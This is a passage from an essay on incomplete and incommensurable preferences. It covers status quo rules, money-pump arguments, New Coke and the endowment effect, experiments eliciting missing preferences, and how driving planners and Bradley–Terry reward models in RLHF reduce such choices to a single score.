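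The rule of keeping what one has also gives no guidance to someone who has nothing yet. In Gerasimou's (2015) model, a person with incomplete preferences may put off choosing when she has nothing and may keep what she has when she has something.

### Mandler: keeping without changing one's mind

Michael Mandler has done more than any other economist to defend the rule as rational. Many behavioural economists suppose that people keep what they have because their preferences change with their possessions. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several people, which makes it impossible to judge whether her decisions leave her better or worse off. He suggests that her preferences stay the same but are incomplete. If so, she has a self-interested reason to keep what she has, and we shouldn't expect her to grow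 out of the habit.

In *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of his book *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) argues that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo until someone offers them an "unambiguously superior option". If they instead choose arbitrarily whenever they have no preference, they endanger the goals they do have, such as becoming richer.

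### A loss the rule prevents

Suppose a dealer offers the curator R in exchange for E. Neither painting is better, so she accepts. A month later he offers to take R back and return E, which he has scratched in his van, lowering its beauty from 7 to 6.8. Neither R nor the scratched painting, E-minus, is better than the other, so she accepts again.

| Painting | Beauty, importance | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.8 |
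|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7, 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| R | 5, 9 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| E-minus | 6.8, 4 | 5.12 | 6.24 |

She could justify the first swap by R's importance and the second by E-minus's beauty. But she now has her original painting with a scratch on it, and E-minus is worse than E however the values are weighted. Being permitted to choose either of two incommensurable options can therefore leave her definitely worse off if she uses the permission twice.

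The keeping rule prevents this because the curator refuses R. Under the rule, she swaps only for a painting that is better at every admissible weight than the one she gives up, so after any number of swaps she has either E or something definitely better than E.

She also can't end up with a painting worse than one she refused. Suppose she refused Y while she had X. Her final painting is either X or better than X. If Y were better than her final painting, it would also be better than X, and she would have accepted it.

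An economist who inferred the curator's preferences from her choices might still call her irrational. Suppose the dealer can also turn E into E-plus by cleaning it, which raises its beauty to 7.2. The curator keeps E when he offers R. If she had R, she would keep it when he offered E-plus. But she would swap E for E-plus. She therefore seems to prefer E to R, R to E-plus and E-plus to E, which is a cycle. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends choices like these as rational. The dealer can't lead her round the cycle, because the only swap she accepts is E for E-plus.

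### A gain the rule gives up

Suppose the dealer will clean E only if the curator first takes R in exchange. She can then swap R for E-plus, which scores 5.28 at a weight of 0.4 and 6.56 at 0.8, and is therefore definitely better than E. Under the keeping rule she refuses R because it isn't definitely better than E, so she never gets E-plus. Even if she made an exception and accepted R, the rule would then require her to keep it, because E-plus isn't definitely better than R.

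Ordinary cases like this are easy to find. The volunteers might have to move into a school gym for six months while builders repair the village hall. If we apply the keeping rule to each move separately, the volunteers should refuse to leave unless the gym is definitely better than the hall. We usually compare the hall as it is with the whole project instead, including the repaired hall at the end.

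This failure may be less serious than ending up with E-minus. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) distinguishes paying for something you could have kept for free from merely passing up a sure benefit. In his example, a donor adds a pound to a gift each time a museum asks for more, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the museum never stops asking. Whenever the museum stops, it could have had another pound, so it must pass up a benefit even if its preferences are impeccable.

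Passing up a sure benefit is therefore not always irrational. But the dealer's offer involves only two swaps, and the curator can get E-plus if she looks ahead, so the rule's caution does look like a mistake in this case.

### Choosing among whole plans

The natural fix is to choose among whole plans instead of single swaps. The curator lists all the paintings she could end up with and rules out any that is definitely worse than another on the list. She may then follow any plan that leads to one of the remaining paintings.

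| Possible swaps | Result under the keeping rule | Results allowed when choosing among plans |
|---|---|---|
| E for R, then R for E-minus | E | E or R |
| E for R, then R for E-plus | E | R or E-plus |

When the dealer offers to clean the painting, the curator must accept R, even though R isn't better than E, because keeping E would leave her with something definitely worse than E-plus. Once she has R, she may either keep it or go on to E-plus. Incommensurability alone therefore doesn't guarantee her permission to keep E, since she can lose that permission when accepting R would let her get E-plus.

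Planning once isn't enough, however. Suppose she accepts R, intending to keep it, and the dealer then offers her E-minus. Only R and E-minus are now available, and neither is better than the other. If she makes a new plan without considering her earlier choices, she may choose E-minus and suffer the loss.

Sami Petersen, who was working on AI agents that lack a preference between some outcomes, proposed a rule that deals with this. Someone may follow a plan only if it meets two conditions:

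- It is among the acceptable plans that are still available. A plan is unacceptable if another available plan is better, or if she is indifferent between it and a plan already ruled out.
- No plan that was acceptable earlier was better than it.

In the dealer's case, the curator must refuse E-minus, even though E is gone, because she could have kept E and E-minus is worse. The second condition only breaks ties between otherwise acceptable plans, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less than another available option.

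Petersen proved that someone who follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse, by her own preferences, than another she could have followed. When she knows what offers are coming, the proof works because a result that no other result beats at the start remains acceptable as the possibilities narrow, and the second condition rules out results that something else did beat. He extended the proof to cases involving chance, where a plan specifies what to do in each eventuality, such as "if the dealer calls again, accept, and otherwise keep R". The proof assumes that her preferences are stable, but it doesn't assume that they are complete.

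The curator can plan only for the offers she knows about. If the dealer doesn't mention that he could clean E, she has no reason to accept R as a step toward E-plus, and may later wish she had. But someone with complete preferences could have the same regret, so we can't blame it on the gaps in her preferences.

The keeping rule requires much less of her, because she only has to compare each offer with what is on the wall, without predicting later offers or remembering earlier ones. It may suit an institution with changing staff and poor records, where a new curator who had never seen E before the scratch might not know that E-minus was a loss. But a curator who knows about a later offer has good reason to set the rule aside and compare whole plans.

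### Gustafsson's argument for complete preferences

Some philosophers draw the more radical conclusion from such trades that rational people don't have incomplete preferences at all. Theirs is a money-pump argument, a kind that Gustafsson introduces with the example of a professor. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full one at $5,000, because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for only a little less money. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes he has his original contract and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the trades.

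The curator's preferences aren't cyclic, so the dealer can't exploit her like this. The dealer might hope that she will swap E for R and then R for E-minus, but she is free to stop at R, so Gustafsson doesn't consider this a plausible scheme for exploiting anyone. He still thinks she would be irrational to accept R if she knew E-minus would follow, because she would risk ending up with something worse than E and couldn't end up with anything better. This principle of precaution gives the same answer as the keeping rule, but Gustafsson shows how a dealer could exploit someone who follows the principle.

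We can adapt his example to the paintings. The dealer announces that he will make up to four offers for E, and that he will leave as soon as the curator accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps E as it is. In order, the offers are:

1. E-minus, which is E with a small scratch (6.8 for beauty)
2. E with a bigger scratch (6.6 for beauty)
3. R
4. R with a scratch (4.8 for beauty)

She works backwards from the end. Neither E nor the scratched R is better than the other, so she might accept the scratched R if the dealer later offered it. So if she refuses the unscratched R, she risks ending up with something worse than it, and she can't get anything better. By the principle of precaution, she would accept the unscratched R.

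Now consider E with the bigger scratch. If she refuses it, she will go on to accept R, and neither R nor E with the bigger scratch is better than the other, so she might accept the bigger scratch. Refusing E-minus therefore risks leaving her with the bigger scratch and can't get her anything better than E-minus. So she accepts E-minus as soon as the dealer offers it, although she could have kept an undamaged E by refusing every offer. Unlike the earlier scheme, this one doesn't depend on her happening to make the choices that suit the dealer.

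Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. Mandler in effect replies that the agent can keep E. Under the keeping rule, she would refuse the scratched R because it isn't better than E. If she knows this in advance, she has nothing to guard against and can refuse the other offers too. Petersen's rule forbids her to accept E-minus, because another available plan leaves her with E.

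Gustafsson considers a similar reply, which he calls the Conservative Approach, on which someone who adopts a plan should follow it as long as they don't prefer to do something else. He agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't see why it would require it. When the dealer offers the scratched R, the only options left are that painting and E, and neither is better. The curator could have had R without a scratch a moment ago, but this is now a sunk cost. He holds that what it is rational for her to choose depends only on the options she still has.

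The curator can accept that choosing the scratched R wouldn't be irrational and still say that she won't choose it, because she has a policy of keeping what she has. Gustafsson answers that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what she expects to do, so her certainty doesn't weaken it. But he also accepts that the rationality of a choice can depend on what we expect to choose later. If she is sure that she will keep E, it is hard to see why she should accept a scratch now to protect herself from an offer she will refuse.

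Gustafsson's argument also relies on the principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force you to be irrational in one possible situation. A museum may never meet a dealer like this one, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that they are common. Someone could reasonably think that the curator should rank the paintings if she meets such a dealer but needn't otherwise.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that R is better than E. It concerns the curator's preferences, which she could make complete by adopting any admissible weight. With a weight of 0.5 she would prefer R, but with 0.8 she would prefer E and could refuse R without appealing to incommensurability.

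### Other policies that avoid the loss

The keeping rule isn't the only policy that prevents the swaps from E to R to E-minus. The curator could instead choose by the average of the ratings, as she did at first. That average weights the ratings equally, so she accepts R and then refuses E-minus, which scores 5.4 against R's 7. Any other single admissible weight would also prevent the full sequence, because she would swap only for a higher score at that weight, and E-minus scores less than E at every admissible weight.

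The curator can't argue that she must reject the score to avoid trading herself into a worse position, because using the score consistently would protect her just as well. Her objection has to be that the score ranks R as better when it isn't. That objection would no longer apply if the trustees proposed to use the score only to choose between paintings neither of which is better, without claiming that it shows which is better.

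There are other possibilities too:

- She could choose the painting whose lowest score is highest, a cautious strategy of the kind that Mandler also mentions. R's lowest score is 5.8 and E's is 5.2, so she would take R and then keep it.
- She could swap freely but never accept anything worse than a painting she has given up. She could then show E and R in alternate years, which the keeping rule forbids.
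- She could use a more technical rule such as the one in *Ensemble prospectism* (2017), which starts from all the complete rankings that are consistent with a person's incomplete one. It is immune to a money pump that Peterson published in 2015.

The keeping rule therefore avoids the loss, but so do other policies, and the curator needs further reasons to prefer it to them. It is simple, it doesn't require her to pick a weight arbitrarily, and it saves the cost and risk of moving paintings. But she may value variety, or expect useful offers that depend on her accepting R. These practical considerations could favour different policies in different museums.

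The argument from trades also gives a clarinettist no reason to refuse a law firm's offer if she expects no others, because the loss requires two swaps. She may stay in the orchestra, but Raz's argument already permitted that.

### Keeping whatever happens to be there

Suppose the curator's predecessor replaced E with R last year because R had the higher score. If the new curator follows the keeping rule, she must refuse an offer to swap R back for E, even though the same rule would have required her predecessor to keep E. Similarly, once the council has replaced the village hall with a community centre, the rule supports keeping the centre. Cohen's principle has a similar result when the replacement is just as good. The keeping rule may therefore disappoint people who want to protect old things, since it protects each replacement as soon as it is in place.

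The curator could avoid this by comparing every offer with E, no matter what is on the wall. Bossert and Suzumura's *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (2007) studies choices that must be at least as good as some reference option, which may or may not be the status quo. If E were her permanent reference, she could accept E or E-plus in exchange for R, but not E-minus. But she would need a reason to choose E as the reference rather than R, or whatever hung there before E. Incommensurability can't be that reason, because it is symmetrical.

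The order of the offers can also matter. Suppose the curator has E, and the dealer owns one painting rated 9 for beauty and 4 for importance, and another rated 6.5 and 9. Each is definitely better than E, but neither is better than the other. If he offers them one at a time, she will accept whichever he shows her first and then refuse the other. She gets a better painting than E either way, but the dealer decides which one. She could prevent this by asking to see everything he has before she chooses.

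Does this dependence on the starting point show that the curator is biased? Nebel discusses a test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect irrational bias towards the status quo. Someone who resists a change in one direction and would also resist a change in the opposite direction should explain why things happen to be best as they are. The curator resists change in both directions. She refuses R, which has less beauty and more importance than E, and she would also refuse a painting rated 9 for beauty and 1 for importance, since it scores 1 less than E at a weight of 0.4.

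But she can say that neither change would be an improvement, and that she would have kept either of the other paintings if it had been there first. She doesn't have to claim that E has the best possible mix of beauty and importance. Her answer is good if the paintings are incommensurable. If she had said that E was better than both, Bostrom and Ord's question would be much harder to answer.

It can also be unclear what the status quo is. Nebel points out that different outcomes can qualify by different criteria. Suppose the museum has always changed the painting in this room every spring. The keeping rule supports leaving E where it is if the status quo is E, but taking it down if the status quo is the yearly change. The curator has to decide which she is trying to keep before the rule can help her.

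## New Coke and the coffee mugs: what people do when they have no preference

Many people act as if they followed the keeping rule, and psychologists have usually attributed this to bias. If they are right, a curator who feels that the old painting should stay may only be showing the same bias. The failure of New Coke in 1985 and a long series of experiments with coffee mugs both bear on whether they are right.

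### The drink that won its taste tests

By 1985, Coca-Cola's lead over Pepsi had been slipping for fifteen years. According to the Ohio Department of Education's *Sweet Sorrow*, the company developed a sweeter cola to beat both Pepsi and the old Coke in blind taste tests, and it succeeded. Coca-Cola's *History of Coca‑Cola* reports that consumers preferred the new formula in tests of nearly 200,000 people. On 23 April 1985 the company announced the new drink, soon known as New Coke, and withdrew the old one.

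Even before the new drink went on sale, Time found people worried that the company would "ruin a good thing". During the protest, Coca-Cola received up to 8,000 calls a day, and some 40,000 people wrote to complain. On 11 July, 79 days after the launch, the company announced that the old drink would return as Coca-Cola Classic. Snopes quotes a statement that the passion for the old drink had surprised the company, and that "you cannot measure it any more than you can measure love, pride, or patriotism". New Coke stayed on sale beside it, later under the name Coke II, until 2002.

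### Why people objected

One explanation is that the blind tests measured how much people liked an unlabelled sample, while the company was deciding whether to withdraw a drink that many of them had bought all their lives. In Chang's terms, taste was the wrong covering consideration for that decision. Coca-Cola now says much the same, that the tests didn't show the bond people felt with the drink.

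There were signs of this at the time. According to Damn Interesting, a popular history site, researchers also asked samplers whether they would drink Coca-Cola if it used the new formula. Most said yes, but about 11 per cent were hostile, including some who had preferred the new taste. Counting how many people prefer each drink doesn't measure how strongly the minority objects. If this explanation is right, New Coke was a worse replacement, and a better survey could have shown it.

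Alternatively, the two drinks may have been incommensurable for many buyers. Someone might like the new taste more, value the old drink's familiarity, and find neither drink better overall. If so, making New Coke slightly tastier wouldn't have made her prefer it. The blind tests couldn't have detected this, because they left familiarity out.

But incommensurability doesn't explain the anger. A buyer who finds neither drink better can't complain that the new one is worse, only that the company removed an option she had reason to choose. That complaint would explain why selling both drinks was a sensible remedy, but it hardly explains why 40,000 people wrote letters.

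The remaining explanation is status quo bias, and Nebel opens his 2015 paper with New Coke as an example. He defines the bias as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. A good sign of it is that the person would lose the preference on learning that the thing was not the status quo. Suppose Coca-Cola had always sold the sweeter drink and replaced it with the other one in 1985. If the same people would have protested just as loudly, they were loyal to whichever drink they already had. The worry before the launch fits this explanation, although people who haven't tasted a new drink also have an ordinary reason to be cautious.

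Nebel thinks such a bias need not be irrational, since Cohen's conservatism may supply a good reason for it. He doubts that it does here, because he doesn't think the old Coke was valuable for its own sake. He grants that some people may have seen it as a cultural artefact or part of a tradition, which would help explain the fierce reaction. He also reports Michael Otsuka's suggestion that the drink had what Cohen called personal value, as the village hall might for the volunteer who met her husband there. Either defence applies better to a lifelong drinker than to someone who just wanted a cold cola.

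Each explanation is probably true of some buyers. We can't tell from the protest how many, because nobody varied one factor while holding the others fixed.

### Twice the price for the same mug

Economists call the extra value that people seem to place on what they own the endowment effect. In the best-known series of experiments on it, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave university coffee mugs to a randomly chosen half of a group, so the owners should not have liked mugs any more than the others did. The researchers asked the owners for the lowest price they would accept and the others for the highest price they would pay. The median owner wanted about $5 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

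Other experimenters leave money out. Suppose that 70 people in 100 prefer a mug to a pen, and that an experimenter hands out 50 mugs and 50 pens at random. About 35 of the people with pens will want a mug, and about 15 of those with mugs will want a pen, so about half the group should swap. The expected share is half for any split in tastes. In practice only about a tenth of people swap.

The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that giving up a mug feels worse than getting one feels good. If gaining a mug is worth $3 to someone and losses count double, she will pay up to $3 for a mug but want at least $6 to sell her own.

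*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, offers a different explanation, which divides a decision into two stages. A person first evaluates the options, and her preferences may turn out to be incomplete. In the second stage, called implementation, she needs a policy for acting when her preferences don't settle the matter. The keeping rule is one such policy, and the article calls it and policies like it conservative.

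Suppose someone definitely prefers a mug to any amount under $3, definitely prefers any amount over $6 to the mug, and has no preference in between. If she keeps what she has whenever she has no preference, she will pay up to $3 for a mug but want at least $6 for her own. She acts as if she were loss-averse, even though owning the mug hasn't changed how much she values it. Mandler draws the same conclusion from his defence of the status quo.

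### Separating caution from loss aversion

To tell the explanations apart, we need a case in which nobody gives anything up. The supplement to *Choices without preferences* reports one. The experimenters showed 470 students a picture of a university mug and asked each student one of four questions. Some imagined selling the mug or buying it. The rest imagined a choice between the mug and a sum of money, with neither yet in hand. After excluding a few answers, the experimenters had these averages:

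| What the student had to complete | Average amount |
|---|---|
| I would sell the mug for any amount above ... | $11.23 |
| I would buy the mug for any amount below ... | $7.02 |
| I would take the money over the mug for any amount above ... | $9.50 |
| I would take the mug over the money for any amount below ... | $7.36 |

The last two questions present the same choice, and neither answer involves a loss. If students had complete preferences and simply reported them, the two averages should be about equal. The gap of $2.14 suggests that students were reluctant to commit to either option over a range of prices, as the conservative account predicts.

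It is still only about half the $4.21 gap between selling and buying prices. Loss aversion might account for the rest, although the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant. The students also only imagined owning a mug, and each answered a single question, so the averages don't show that any one student had such a range.

The questions are modelled on an earlier experiment on the word "tall". Nicolao Bonini and colleagues asked some Italians for the smallest height that makes a man tall, and the average answer was 181.5 cm. They asked others for the greatest height at which a man is not tall, and the average was 160.5 cm. Nobody loses anything by calling a man of 170 cm tall, but people seem unwilling to call him either tall or not tall. If mug prices follow the same pattern, the gap fits Broome's view, that "better" is vague, at least as well as it fits Raz's.

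The swapping experiments are harder for the conservative account to explain alone. If only people with a definite preference swap, and chance gives half of them the item they like less, then a swapping rate of 10 per cent implies that 80 per cent of the group had no preference, which is a high share for a choice between a mug and a pen. Some people may keep the item because they think it rude to hand back a gift, or because swapping isn't worth the bother.

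### How the cautious policy performs

The article also claims that a conservative policy is an effective way to act on incomplete preferences. Its supplement tests this with simulated traders. Each trader holds two goods, each with two ratings, and ranks one good above another only if it does better on one rating and no worse on the other. In each of 50 rounds, a trader may exchange one good for a randomly drawn alternative. In each of a million pairs, the two traders received matching offers but used different policies.

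- Traders who followed the keeping rule often finished with definitely better goods than traders who decided unclear cases at random. The reverse happened in only 0.24 per cent of runs.
- Another policy was to decide the first unclear cases at random and then treat those decisions as precedents. These traders never did definitely worse than the cautious ones, and did definitely better in 0.34 per cent of runs.
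- When each precedent had a 1 per cent chance of being lost from memory in every round, the cautious traders sometimes came out ahead. At 10 per cent their advantage was much larger.

This supports the suggestion that the keeping rule suits a museum with changing staff and poor records. But the offers were random, so the simulations don't cover a dealer who plans his offers in advance or announces that accepting R will lead to a cleaned E.

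If the conservative account is right, the mug results don't show that a curator who keeps E is making a mistake, because a reasonable policy would produce the same pattern. The results don't justify her policy either, because refusing to trade can be common without being reasonable. The case for her policy still depends on what would happen if she followed a different one.

### Looking for missing preferences directly

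The mug experiments provide indirect evidence that people lack a preference, based on the prices they name. A more direct method has to distinguish having no preference from being indifferent. Most experiments can't do this because they make everyone pick exactly one option.

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, relaxes this in two ways. Subjects could choose several options from a menu, and half of them could also put off choosing at a small expected cost. Someone who is indifferent between two options is happy with either and has no reason to pay for a delay, but someone who can't rank them may think a delay worth paying for. An early version of the work, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), reports 282 subjects.

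*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes the half of the experiment in which everyone had to choose. The options were six pairs of gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants near the University of St Andrews, each pair worth £20. Subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs, and one menu, drawn at random, determined their reward. Those who had selected every pair on that menu got one at random. Those who had selected only some could take one of those, but lost some of their cash if they took a different pair instead. So it was risky for subjects to select a pair they didn't want.

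Gerasimou then tested how closely each subject's 50 decisions matched three models, one with complete preferences and two with incomplete ones. About 55 per cent of subjects fitted one of the models well. The model with complete preferences fitted best for 33 per cent of all subjects, and a model with incomplete preferences fitted best for 22 per cent. The incomplete preferences also often showed the differences between indifference and indecision that theory predicts.

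These shares depend on the method. The earlier analysis tested only complete preferences, on 138 subjects who had to choose. It counted 72 per cent of them as a good match, allowing up to 15 mistakes in each subject's 50 decisions. Most of those subjects were also indifferent between at least two of the options, so some of what looks like a missing preference in other experiments may be indifference.

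Other experiments find missing preferences too, but disagree about how common they are:

- Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, offered people real goods. Those who could defer at a small cost made more consistent choices than those who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard theory did.
- Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, used gambles for money. About 40 per cent of subjects reported that they couldn't rank some gambles, though generally they did so rarely. Indirect signs, such as inconsistency when they had to choose, appeared in up to 98 per cent.
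- Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed a test that allows for indifference and for people who mix options to hedge their bets. Some choices still didn't fit broad classes of complete preferences.
- Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. Few deferred. By the last round 57.5 per cent chose as if they had complete preferences, nearly twice the share in the first, though nobody had given them any feedback.

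The last result suggests that people sometimes lack a preference only because they haven't finished thinking. Those who make up their minds after seeing a menu five times may have worked out what they wanted, or may just have settled into a habit. Lotteries for money are also unlikely to involve incommensurable values, because every prize is in the same currency.

Even a preference that stays incomplete is a fact about the chooser. A person may fail to rank two careers when one is in fact better, because she is tired or badly informed. She may also rank two incommensurable careers without hesitation, because her parents ranked them that way. So the 22 per cent in Gerasimou's experiment aren't evidence for Raz's view, and the 33 per cent aren't evidence against it.

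For *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. At some point, 26 per cent said they didn't know which was better. Burone and Decancq argue that these answers reflected real difficulty rather than carelessness, partly because they were associated with longer response times. They leave open whether the cause was unfamiliar trade-offs, preferences still taking shape, or incommensurable values.

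They mainly study what happens when someone needs a score anyway. They measure a person's well-being by the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would make her life as good for her as it is now. For someone with incomplete preferences, this is a range. Suppose Ann's range runs from €1,000 to €3,000 a month and Ben's from €1,500 to €1,800. Ann is worse off if we score people by the bottom of the range, and Ben is worse off if we score them by the top. In the Dutch data, only 42 per cent of those in the worst-off tenth on the first method were still there on the second. If a government directed help to the worst-off tenth, its choice of method would therefore change many of the people it helped, and the respondents' own preferences don't determine which method it should choose.

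## A driving planner and a reward model: AI objectives reduced to one number

A government that wants to help its worst-off tenth has to rank people, even if their preferences don't settle the order. Autonomous software has to rank its options much more often. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Kangyu Wang, 2025) describes how a driverless car chooses its path. At every time step, the planning software considers several paths, scores each one with a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest score. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios.

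Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist. Staying behind rates 1 for risk and 6 for delay, and overtaking rates 3 for risk and 2 for delay, where lower is better. If *w* is the weight on risk, then

- staying behind costs *w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 5*w*
- overtaking costs 3*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + *w*

The two paths have equal costs when *w* is 2/3. At a weight of 0.6 the car overtakes, because overtaking costs 2.6 and staying behind costs 3.0. At 0.7 it stays behind, because staying behind costs 2.5 and overtaking costs 2.7. If every weight from 0.5 to 0.8 is admissible, neither path is better, but the planner uses only one weight and so ranks one path above the other. An engineer who changed the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 would change what the car does behind every such cyclist, and nothing in the planner's output would show that the choice had been open.

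The planner also chooses again at every time step. If the two costs were nearly equal, small changes in the traffic might make the car pull out, drop back and pull out again. Engineers could prevent this by slightly lowering the cost of whichever path the car is already on. That would work like Cohen's bias in favour of existing things, though its purpose would be safety rather than respect for the path.

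### How a reward model gets its scores

Nobody can write down cost terms that define a good answer to every question a person might ask a chatbot. Developers therefore show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give each answer a score that fits the raters' choices. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

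Developers usually fit the scores with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each answer *i* has a hidden strength *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the chance that a rater prefers *i* to *j* is *p<sub>i</sub>*/(*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*). If we write each strength as *e* to the power of a score *r*, this becomes

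P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 makes it 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, this is still the most common objective for reward models.

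With this method, engineers don't have to choose weights, because raters judge each answer as a whole. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, recommends the method for that reason. Following Chang, it points out that helpfulness and harmlessness may share no unit, but that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is clearly better for humanity than explaining it. The post therefore advises developers to ask raters which answer is better with respect to one covering consideration, such as benefit to humanity, rather than train a separate model for each value and combine the results.

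This seems like good advice for the bomb. But the post assumes that better, worse and equally good are the only ways two answers can compare, and a reward model trained this way still gives each answer a single number. It will rank two answers that are on a par as confidently as it ranks the refusal above the bomb.

### Correcting a spelling mistake

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. Answer A is encouraging, and answer B is blunt but more thorough. Raters split evenly between them, so A and B get the same score, say 0. A-plus is A with a spelling mistake corrected, and 90 per cent of raters prefer it to A, so its score is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. Since B has the same score as A, the model must predict that 90 per cent of raters prefer A-plus to B.

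If raters split evenly between answers A and B, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose A-plus, a slightly improved A, over B as often as they choose it over A. But raters who find A and B on a par have hardly more reason to choose A-plus over B than they had to choose A, so they may still split about evenly. This is the small improvement argument, stated as a failed prediction. The model can represent a tie between A and B only by treating them as interchangeable, which incommensurable answers aren't.

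The size of the lead also depends on how many raters agree about an improvement rather than how much it matters. If 99 per cent had preferred the corrected version, its lead would have been about 4.6 instead of 2.2 for the same correction. Raz's test uses slight but obvious improvements, and the model is likely to give these too large a lead.

Developers could also collect the missing comparison, between A-plus and B. Suppose equal numbers of raters make each of the three comparisons, and those comparing A-plus with B split evenly. No set of scores fits all three results. The best fit gives A-plus 0.58, B 0 and A −0.58.

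| Comparison | Raters | Predicted from the first two comparisons | Predicted after fitting all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus preferred to A | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| A preferred to B | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| A-plus preferred to B | 50% | 90% | 64% |

The extra data improve the last prediction but make the other two worse. The model now also ranks B above A, though the raters never did. Statisticians have shown that fitting recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts instead from the comparisons and studies whether the model can represent them, which it can't in this example.

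An even split doesn't prove that anyone finds the answers on a par. Half the raters may definitely prefer encouragement and the other half bluntness, and correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't change either half's preference. The model's prediction would be wrong in the same way. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that disagreements between raters often come from differences in perspective rather than noise, and that standard reward models still clearly favour one answer in such pairs. It suggests that a reward model should ideally treat them as ties or give one answer only a small lead. That would be an improvement, but A and B were already tied before the correction to A, and the correction broke the tie.

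### Any lead counts

If a developer uses the scores to decide whether to replace one answer with another, A-plus replaces B because a spelling mistake in A was corrected, even though B never contained that mistake. Even a much smaller lead, such as 0.04, has the same effect, although it means the model predicts that only 51 per cent of raters would prefer the replacement.

The obvious remedy is to replace an answer only if the new answer's lead is larger than some margin. This fails with the scores from the first two comparisons, because A-plus leads both A and B by 2.2, so any margin large enough to protect B would also prevent the correction of A. A margin of 1 works with the scores from all three comparisons, because A-plus leads A by about 1.15 and B by only 0.58, so it replaces A but not B.

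But suppose A contained two spelling mistakes. Correcting the first gives A-plus, correcting the second as well gives A-plus-plus, and all three versions are on a par with B. For each correction to go ahead, it must raise the score by more than the margin, so A-plus-plus must score more than two margins above A. B would then have to be within one margin of both A and A-plus-plus, which is impossible. A margin can therefore allow for one small improvement, but not for a series of clear ones.

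### Raters who answer "equal" or "can't compare"

Some of this trouble begins with what developers ask raters. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally make raters state a preference and don't let them say that two answers are incomparable, and concludes that the procedure is "flawed from the start".

Earlier researchers offered more choices. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and could prefer one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split and left the pairs that people couldn't compare out of the database. The scores were therefore based only on the comparisons people could make, but two clips that everyone had found incomparable still got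 scores, which ranked them.

Adding ties to the statistical model doesn't solve the problem either, though *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that this captures human preferences more accurately. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes two classical versions. In Davidson's, from 1970, the chances of a win for *i*, a win for *j* and a tie are in the proportions

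*e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup>* : *e<sup>r<sub>j</sub></sup>* : *ν e*<sup>(*r<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>j</sub>*)/2</sup>,

where a larger *ν* makes ties more common. In Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, the lead has to clear a threshold before a win becomes likely. In both, the chances depend only on the difference between the scores. So if A and B have the same score, the prediction for A-plus against B is the same as for A-plus against A, ties included. Raters would have to call A and its corrected version a tie as often as they call A-plus and B a tie, and there is no reason to expect that.

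### The reward hypothesis

The belief that one number can express any goal is older than chatbots. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent gets a numerical reward after each action and learns to increase its total reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such a reward.

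*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that a common kind of reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can't express some objectives. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, and we want it to do a different job in each but don't mind which job it does where. For "sweep, then dust" to beat "sweep, then sweep", dusting must earn more than sweeping in the second room, but for "dust, then sweep" to beat "dust, then dust", sweeping must earn more there. No reward of this kind can meet both conditions. The problem doesn't come from incommensurability, and we can solve it by letting the reward depend on what the robot did in the first room.

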